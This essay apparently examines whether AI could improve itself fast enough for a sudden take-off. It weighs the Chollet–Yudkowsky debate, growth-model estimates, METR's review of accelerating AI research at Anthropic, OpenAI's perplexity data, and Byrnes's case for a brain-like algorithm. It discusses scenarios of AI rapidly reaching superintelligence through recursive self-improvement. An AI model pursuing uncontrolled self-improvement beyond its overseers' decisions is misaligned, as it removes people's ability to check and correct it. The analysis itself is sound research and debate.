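Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that bottlenecks and diminishing returns both limit self-improving systems. He wrote that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts will hold it back. He considered science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because it produces better tools and methods for doing science. Yet he thought that physics had advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, despite the better tools. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. He concluded that self-improving systems in practice progress linearly or along an S-curve, and that exponential progress is out of reach.

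In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed to world economic output, which has grown exponentially even though it depends on a great many inputs. Each input must have kept up, or people found a way round it. He broadly agreed that science had recently progressed linearly, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he would not expect a single unified AI to have. Human brains also can't hold all of science, and every new person has to learn it from the beginning, whereas one AI could copy what another knows.

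The exponential growth of world output refutes the claim that exponential progress is impossible, but it is little evidence about acceleration. Exponential growth at a constant rate corresponds to *r* = 1 in the table above, and even that growth occurred with the help of a growing population and many more researchers. Chollet's claim about physics is also hard to assess, because there is no unit for progress in physics. Counting major discoveries might show a different rate of progress than measuring the accuracy of predictions.

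Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed more directly about whether human thought limits AI research. Chollet wrote that our brains had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast, and who could use computers but couldn't run new physics or biology experiments. He supposed progress might become 50 times as fast instead of a thousand, since the researchers would have to wait for their computers. He thought computers a thousand times as fast would make today's researchers at most 5 times as productive.

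In the growth model, the guess that a thousandfold increase in thinking gives 50 times the progress means that 1,000^*λ* = 50, so *λ* is about 0.57. The feedback would accelerate only if *β* were below 0.57. Yudkowsky's thought experiment is a good reason to think that faster minds would speed up AI research, but it doesn't show how quickly the remaining ideas would become harder to find, so an AI could make research 50 times as fast for a while and progress could still slow down.

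Chollet also argued that exceptionally intelligent people don't gain exceptional power over the world, because intelligence depends on its surroundings, tools and culture. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are very much alike, so the small differences between people are little evidence of what a very different mind could do. Someone using Chollet's reasoning could have looked at the cleverest chimpanzees and concluded that no primate would ever walk on the Moon. AlphaGo Zero, then two months old, had taken three days to surpass a body of knowledge about Go that no person could have rebuilt alone.

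He replied to the argument from limits that something can be bounded and still be dangerous. His example was a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill anyone in a fireproof suit. He is correct about limits in general, and his point matches what the growth model implies about infinity. But whether AI would improve tenfold or a millionfold before it slowed down depends on where the limits are, and neither of them had a way to estimate that.

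### Do these arguments depend on deep learning?

Most of the arguments from diminishing returns would apply to any technology. Thorstad's examples of drugs, crops and chips have nothing to do with neural networks, and Chollet's bottlenecks would slow down a symbolic AI too. If good ideas ran out too quickly for automated research to accelerate, Yudkowsky's seed AI would also have stalled, however well it understood its own code. These arguments therefore can't support the claim that neural networks in particular prevent a fast take-off. Someone who accepts them should have doubted a fast take-off even before deep learning.

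The numerical estimates depend more on how people build AI now. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the benefit engineers get from current AI tools. Eth and Davidson halved their estimate of *r* mainly because progress may have depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments. They would have needed a much smaller correction, or none, for a program that people could improve by reading and reasoning alone.

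Epoch AI's estimates also allow a rough comparison of neural networks with software that people can read. Returns were 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for solving logical conditions, where programmers write the code by hand. They were 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, which use neural networks. There is no sign in these figures that opacity makes returns diminish unusually fast, but they cover too few fields and are too uncertain to establish that the two kinds of software are equally easy to improve.

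The blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies its argument from diminishing returns only to the current way of building AI. It says a capable enough system might escape diminishing returns by finding entirely new abstractions and architectures. The post expects a version of this in the coming decade, at first through researchers working with AI agents. The easy improvements to a new method would not yet have been made, so returns could start high again, as they may have done in the early years of deep learning. Estimates of *r* from today's systems cannot establish how high those returns would be or how long they would last.

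## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already helps with AI research, and most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, by its own measurement, its language model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. We can't work out how much faster research has become from this share alone, because that depends on how much time people used to spend writing code. If they spent a quarter of their time on it, and AI now did all of it instantly, research would be only a third faster.

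### What AI does inside the companies

Anthropic also merges about eight times as much code as it used to. In July, METR (2026) gave several reasons for caution about what this implies for researchers' productivity. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same job. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered with before, and these may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may be writing code with AI just because it's fun.

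In one of Anthropic's own tests, which is closer to research, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person typically needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the program can't have been optimised very hard beforehand if someone can speed it up that much in a day. Leading companies have presumably worked much harder on the code that trains their largest models.

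The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a harder version of the task that METR tried. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps, or about 4.4 percent per step on average. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent, and that they spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

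METR gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve on it. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, people would have gained about 4 percent for the same money. That estimate is very rough, since it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable, though many were not very original.

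By Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code, Claude "led" under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, always under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share can also rise without people leading fewer projects. For example, if people still lead 100 projects a month, as they did before, and Claude now leads 35 small ones that nobody would have started otherwise, Claude's share is 26 percent when every project counts equally.

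### Research without a clear score

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. It also published its AI's success rates on real research tasks of different lengths, and updated them in November.

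Those success rates are less impressive than the announcement. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's systems succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. For Google's systems, the figure is about nine minutes. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

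Naam compares these figures with predictions from benchmarks, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because benchmarks measure length by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the predictions would still be three or four times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent task length grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. This slow growth is better evidence against an acceleration than the short task lengths are, though researchers may have started giving the AI harder tasks of the same length.

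An AI can speed up research even if it often fails. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, the AI succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes ten minutes. A researcher who tries the AI first spends 70 minutes on average instead of 120. Trying the AI first doesn't save time when checking takes as long as doing the task, or when nobody can tell whether the result is right.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on research of that kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of credit for running AI models. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The main obstacle was turning the experiments into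 findings that experts in the subject would accept, rather than writing code or running the experiments. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

The two cases show that such agents can fail at research while succeeding at engineering, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. An agent that succeeded 70 percent of the time would still fail both tests 9 percent of the time. The researchers who judged the answers had also already reached their own conclusions about the questions.

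Anthropic's data suggest that AI is improving at smaller research decisions. Anthropic compared the next steps that its best model and its researchers chose in research sessions, and the model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In one AI safety project with a measurable goal, Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap at a cost of about $18,000, while two researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. But a good research project requires many good choices of next step, and a worthwhile question to begin with.

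### How much faster do people work?

METR has tried to measure AI's effect on programmers by having them do some tasks with AI and others without. In early 2025, open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI. In an update, METR (2026) reported that some of the same developers later took 18 percent less time with AI, though the uncertainty range was 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less time, though this result was also uncertain. The later trials probably missed some of the largest gains because the experiment lost certain developers and tasks.

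People report much larger gains in surveys. In a METR (2026) survey, participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic reported a fourfold increase in its staff's productivity with Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12-fold by October, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

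It isn't clear what people mean by such answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one strict reading of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy with AI or with no AI and technical staff who could all do four hours of work in every hour. Someone who finishes one task four times as fast may have gained much less than that.

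Even if the answers were accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less, because research needs chips as well as labour. In Ho and Whitfill's version of the growth model, the speed of research rises only with the cube root of research labour. In its July note, METR guesses more generously that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research and development, which implies an exponent of about 0.55 instead of one third.

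| Gain that Anthropic's staff reported | Speed of research with exponent 1/3 | Speed with exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Mythos Preview) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 times (Mythos 5) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 12 times (internal model, October) | 2.3 | 3.9 |

A doubling in the speed of research could thus mean that staff are about 12 times as productive but short of chips, or that they are only 3.5 times as productive and chips matter less. Doubling the speed again would take another eightfold gain in productivity if the exponent is one third, but only another 3.5-fold gain if it is 0.55.

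### Has progress itself sped up?

Faster researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas may become harder to find at the same time. The best available models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index show little sign of a recent acceleration. The top score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is about 15 points a year, the same pace as since 2024. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, which implies about 17 points a year since March. This is not clearly faster, because the scores are uncertain by roughly 3 points either way.

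The index had already sped up in 2024, before AI could do much research. Epoch AI notes that this coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. It compared four measures and found that three were best described by separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. So a new method invented by people can speed up progress without any feedback from AI, and not every measure will show it.

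In OpenAI's data, however, log-perplexity began falling much faster after February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted lines to these data for METR, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and found that the decline was about seven times as fast as before.

In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investments in computing power, and only "in a smaller part to automation". But AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models. If OpenAI's account is right, the most striking curve in the public data comes mainly from work that people began before AI could help much. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes more modestly from the chart that pretraining has not run out of gains.

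The choice of which models to build and release also affected the curve. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a log-perplexity of 0.876, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same more than a year later. The first part of the steep decline in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level the company had already reached. The later part fell well below that level, to about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems.

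*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* doubts Ord's suggestion that the bend is an artefact of the measurement, but mentions a related problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, the same text contains fewer of them, and each is harder to predict.

Suppose, for illustration, that the new method needs 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code. A model exactly as good as GPT-4, which scored about 0.91, would then score

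0.91 / 0.95 ≈ 0.96

GPT-4o scored 0.904. The apparent improvement of 0.006 would really be about 0.05. OpenAI may have corrected for this. If it didn't, progress before 2026 was faster than it looks on the chart, and the bend is less sharp. But a change of tokens in 2024 could not produce the steep decline in 2026.

The test text could also distort the more recent figures. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. If later models trained on more code that resembles this sample, they might predict it better without improving as much at other tasks. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokens, and it scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company other than OpenAI can therefore reach such scores, but the speed of progress can't be measured from a single model.

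### Why the measures disagree

The capability index and log-perplexity measure different stages of AI development. Kaplan compared them in December 2026, using Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
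| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability index rose by 22 points while log-perplexity hardly changed, because the gains came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at prediction but scored much lower on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

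Pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but the index could therefore still have risen at its usual pace if gains from later training slowed. Pretraining would then have replaced later training as the main source of progress. The available data are not enough to confirm this explanation. A delay in the index would also be unsurprising, because developers still have to learn how to use a better pretrained model.

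Neither scale measures how large an improvement is in terms of research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that log-perplexity has an unknown minimum, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As models approach that minimum, the curve should flatten, but smaller reductions would then correspond to larger gains in ability, so a flattening curve would not prove that progress had slowed.

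### METR's review of Anthropic

In May 2026, Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether an acceleration had started at Anthropic. He thought it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos seemed to be a jump, but an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training compute might have caused it.

METR then investigated from 12 August to 29 October, with access to Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about 15 key employees. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that quotes METR's review at length, METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, and data on spending on AI agents.

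METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the AECI, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent range from 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

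METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the pace of progress to double. Steady growth in compute would not explain the doubling. If training runs grew threefold a year both before and after October 2025, for example, they should have contributed about as much progress per year in both periods. METR had Anthropic's compute figures and could check whether growth had sped up. Kaplan later disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That makes enormous training runs a less likely explanation, though it does not show how compute grew from model to model.

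METR's finding covers Anthropic's training compute but not its other spending. The company may also have bought more chips for experiments, hired more people or paid for better data. Naam reports that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that they leave open how much came from AI.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it judged rather than measured. METR thought AI was the main cause partly because interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling of the pace and because it had ruled out faster growth in training compute. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

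If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier one. AI therefore makes progress about

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. At METR's low figure for the acceleration, 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.2, and at its high figure, 3, it gives about 2.1.

Before the review, METR's researchers thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, according to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They reasoned that, given diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more compute, progress could accelerate only with a large increase in something else. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. The review should carry more weight because it changed the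 minds of people who expected a different result.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up rose quickly during the autumn. In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up, and its system card (the technical report it publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised the figure to 1.7. METR arrived at 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. Because the data changed along with the estimates, the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't show that research became that much faster within weeks. A twofold pace in October is also compatible with Anthropic's September finding, because a pace has to last for some time to count as sustained.

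The unreleased models may also explain part of the difference between METR's result and Epoch AI's index, which ranks models that the public can use. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up, since matching a competitor can take less work than reaching the same level first. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up, and METR acknowledges that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a company moves from behind the leader to the front, its own pace rises even if the best model in the world keeps improving at the same rate.

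METR also warns that the AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify. AI improves most easily at such tasks, so the index may overstate general progress. But METR thinks its estimate of the acceleration may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

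METR takes no payment for such reviews, but AI companies give it access to their models, which it uses in its own work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. Among other complaints, METR said that a staff survey in the report had too small a sample and was poorly designed to measure risk.

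### From acceleration to a self-sustaining loop

In the growth model, a loop whose strength *k* is below the threshold of 1 eventually makes progress 1 / (1 − *k*) times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast and the effect has settled down, then *k* is about

1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 0.4

METR's wider range gives about 0.2 to 0.5. The middle value lies between Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 and Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6. This figure is very rough, because AECI points are not the same thing as the level of software in the model.

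However, the effect may not have levelled off yet. A loop with a *k* above 1 would also have to double the pace once before it could double it again, so early on it might look like a weak loop about to level off. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know whether the pace keeps rising when staff and chips grow no faster than before. One year of data from one company can't establish that, particularly if something else started the acceleration and AI began driving it later.

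METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, and it saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its latest view.

People still do an important part of the work. METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that no AI could yet create its successor, but that one might be able to soon. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures and expects Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an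 "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, as it did in mathematics, as early as 2027, though he acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

The timing of Anthropic's models gives some idea of how fast a self-improvement loop could currently run. The company finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. If each had helped build the next, a generation would have taken one or two months, so at most one would fit into a four-week take-off. But the training runs may have overlapped, leaving each model little time to contribute to the next.

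Anthropic has since decided to slow this cycle. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research how to make future models more capable, and it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either measure. If Anthropic keeps to them, its progress in early 2027 may slow for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns, which will make the strength of the loop even harder to estimate.

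## Could a different kind of AI make a fast take-off more likely?

Nearly all the estimates of training times, research returns and computing needs come from the kinds of neural networks that companies build today. If someone found a method that learned as well with a thousandth of the computation, few of those estimates would still apply.

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects something like this to happen. He argued in 2025 that a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, which nobody has found yet, could take AI from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further research. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think a sudden take-off requires recursive self-improvement. He expects recalcitrance, in Bostrom's equation, to be so low that ordinary human effort would be enough, and AIs doing research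 would only shorten the end of an already short process.

### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Byrnes's case rests on four premises:

- Large language models will never become AGI.
- A fairly simple learning algorithm produces human intelligence.
- That algorithm needs little computing power.
- Once it does anything impressive, very little research separates it from superintelligence.

He believes the first because language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, so what people already know should limit them. The history of language models partly contradicts this premise. In Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, says that AI now proves interesting conjectures and sometimes finds a new way to think about a problem, but has done nothing comparable to founding group theory. Models learned much of this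 from automatic checks, so the limit may still hold for skills that nobody can check.

The evidence for a simple algorithm comes from the human cortex, a fairly uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units. About 25,000 genes have to describe the whole brain as well as the rest of the body. With that one brain design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors on the savannah didn't need. But a simple algorithm can still take a long time to find. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which took many years of research to develop.

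Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computing power developers used for the language models of 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. To fit 20 years of growing up into two weeks, the AI would have to learn about 520 times as fast as a person. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of more than a hundredfold, but at exactly a hundredfold the training would take over ten weeks.

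Memory is one reason to think Byrnes's single gaming card is optimistic. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the capacity of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because nobody knows how many of those connections an AI would need.

The last premise matters most for speed. Byrnes puts the remaining research at between zero and 30 person-years, and says *AI 2027* puts it at millions. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which started from nothing and had to work its way up to human level, so anything that stopped such a system from surpassing people would probably have stopped it from matching them. Once it reached human level, its developers could give it more units, run it faster, or let many copies share what they learn. He says anyone who expects a gradual take-off has to name a bottleneck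 that lets the new AI impress people but keeps it from superintelligence for years.

He concludes that AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most about two years, and perhaps in close to no time if a single training run passed through every stage. Most of that range is too long for a fast take-off. But he starts counting well before AI reaches human level, so going from human-level to far superhuman AI would take only part of that time.

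If Byrnes is right about computing power, the argument from trial and error fails even for an AI that nobody understands. If each training run took two weeks on ten chips, a company with 100,000 chips could try 10,000 full-sized variants at once. It could then find improvements quickly by blind trial and error, although a four-week take-off would have time for only two rounds in a row.

### What language models leave untested

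Byrnes relates the history of language models to an older dispute. One side holds that researchers who take up a task soon get close to the most efficient way of doing it with the data and hardware they have. For example, Christiano thought in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and all the technology of 2017 except its AI, could plausibly get close to the best machine learning results of 2017 in three years, or 60 person-years of work. The other side expects a long series of improvements that takes many thousands of person-years to discover.

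Byrnes mostly takes the first side. He thinks language models support it, though not strongly, because a few changes brought most of the gains in their core learning method. Even if he is right about the history, it shows only that people can refine a known method quickly. It doesn't test whether the brain's algorithm is simple, how much computation it needs, or how far its first impressive version would be from superintelligence.

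He also expects the take-off to be more sudden because his algorithm would differ from language models in two ways. It wouldn't depend on a huge collection of training data, so nobody would have to spend years improving one, and it would need so little computation that researchers could test ideas much faster. Both differences are assumptions about an algorithm nobody has seen. They would explain a sudden take-off if he is right, but they don't make it more likely that he is.

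### Would the new approach also improve in steps?

Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that a weaker version of any new approach would come first. Developers might combine it with language models, and it would then add to existing trends instead of replacing them. He also expects the first useful version to need a lot of computing power. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster would train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

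He answers that the bottleneck is efficiency. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take time. Byrnes doubts that adding imitation would help an early version, because a person who automatically repeated whatever other people said in a given situation would probably learn less.

Both of them use evidence from Go. Greenblatt notes that one version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to slightly above the best in about 25 hours of training. So an approach that learns from scratch can cross the human range very quickly, but Go programs in general took years to cross it. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human took 30 to 300 times as much computation.

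For AI in general he expects slower gains. He measures them in standard deviations, a unit of how much people differ from one another: a person one standard deviation above average does better than about 84 percent of people. His estimate for Go implies a distance of about 5.5 standard deviations, and he expects AI at the level of top experts to gain about 1.2 for every tenfold increase in computation. The same distance would then take

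10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 40,000

times as much computation. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, better methods alone would take more than four years to make up for that. But Greenblatt's rate is a guess from language models, and a different algorithm need not share it.

Evolution gives another reason to expect progress in steps. It can only build on changes that are useful straight away, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many parts that each helped a little. If there are 20 such parts, an AI with half of them might be very expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled worker. But engineers don't have to add the parts in the order evolution did, so their AI might not work until it has the last part, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until it has the last piece.

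Greenblatt also cites investment in AI. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect before it became extremely powerful, whereas people who expected a gradual take-off predicted the enormous investment that weaker systems have since attracted. Greenblatt treats this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view, which would lower the probability of a sudden take-off from 50 percent to 33 percent, or from 90 percent to 82 percent. That weight seems reasonable, because the investment went into language models. It is evidence against the idea that weak AI would attract little interest, but much weaker evidence about an algorithm that nobody has invested in yet.

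In 2025 Greenblatt gave a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone else had built powerful AI. He gave about 10 percent to a less extreme event, a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. The second figure matters more to most readers because a large company could also find the new approach. He expects fast progress even without a new approach, and his median guess in the interview with Patel is that fully automated research would bring four or five years of progress in one year.

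Gradual progress in a new approach might still surprise almost everyone. Because language models can already do so much, a rival method will attract little attention until it does something they can't. As language models improve, a rival will have to develop further before people notice it, so its arrival will seem more abrupt.

### Do new methods continue the old trend?

Some people accept that AGI needs a new approach and conclude that it must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander replies with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If *t* years have passed since the last discovery of a given size, the chance of another within the next *T* years is

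*T* / (*t* + *T*)

The transformer was nine years old, so there was a 50 percent chance of an equally important discovery within the next nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there was a 25 percent chance within about five years. These figures depend on which discoveries one counts. Alexander also lists reasoning models, which date from 2024, and measuring from them gives a 25 percent chance of a comparable discovery within only eight months.

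He also thinks a new method wouldn't change the pace of progress. Companies won't risk much on alternatives while bigger language models keep getting better. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress "at the same rate" from wherever language models stalled.

History only partly supports this idea. Reasoning models improved faster than other models on most of Epoch AI's measures, so a new method can change the rate of improvement. Alexander's own argument about delay also suggests that a jump is possible. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up. Companies have now done that scaling, so they could give a new method vast computing power immediately. If an innovation that depends on scale, like the transformer, were discovered today, it could show most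 of its advantage in its first large training run.

Getting that first run to work may take a while, though. Greenblatt thinks reasoning training could have produced interesting results on GPT-3, years before o1, if someone had scaled it up and done it well. He thinks the obstacle was getting many technical details and settings right, and that having more chips later made mistakes in them matter less. AI systems that did research and wrote code without bugs could shorten this stage, so a new idea might spread through the field much faster than reasoning training did.

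Investors are already funding alternatives to language models, even though language models are still improving. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes several of them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to develop world models, which predict the consequences of actions. Other companies want AI to learn mainly from its own experience. If either approach let an AI learn a new job from a few examples, a shortage of data would no longer slow a take-off much.

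Learning from experience can be slow as well. Waymo's self-driving system has covered over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, many times what a human needs to learn to drive. A good world model could replace much of that practice with trials run inside the model, but so far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks. As Transformer notes, language models may reach AGI before any of the alternatives are ready.

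### Neural networks that write readable programs

A neural network might also recreate the conditions of seed AI by writing a successor in ordinary code. *Constructability* (2024) proposes using language models to build plainly coded AI, or a hybrid of code and neural networks, and to improve it through explicit changes that people can read. The goal is safety, and *Constructability* acknowledges that the plan may not be workable yet. But an AI that could read its successor's design could also change many parts of it at once and test the result without months of training.

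Language models can already write small, readable models of a world. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model turns a game's rules and some sample play into a Python program, which a conventional search program uses to look ahead and choose moves. This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of ten games, four of which were invented for the test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a 29–1 win at Connect Four over the same language model playing without such a program, and its experiments cost about $2 in total.

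*Mind-Studio* (2026) applies the idea to harder games, namely Atari games in which the player can't see everything that matters, and reports more faithful simulations for two of three games with random events. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that read an environment's source code and write a program to act in it. Researchers would usually train a neural network by trial and error instead.

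These systems all work in small worlds with definite rules. Nobody can give an AI the source code of a hospital or a stock market. Even in a game, a program that predicts every tested move correctly may be wrong about rare positions, and a search that looks far ahead may steer play towards those positions. Writing a good Connect Four program doesn't make the language model any better at writing programs, so there is no feedback loop yet.

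François Chollet, who called an intelligence explosion impossible in 2017, is now working on a more general version. According to The Decoder, a neural network in his design extracts reusable pieces from large amounts of data and identifies which ones might help solve a new problem. A symbolic search then assembles them into a program, and useful new pieces are added to a growing library. Eurisko also built up its own rules but had nothing to guide its search for good ones. A neural network could provide that guidance, so Eurisko's failure is weak evidence against such a system.

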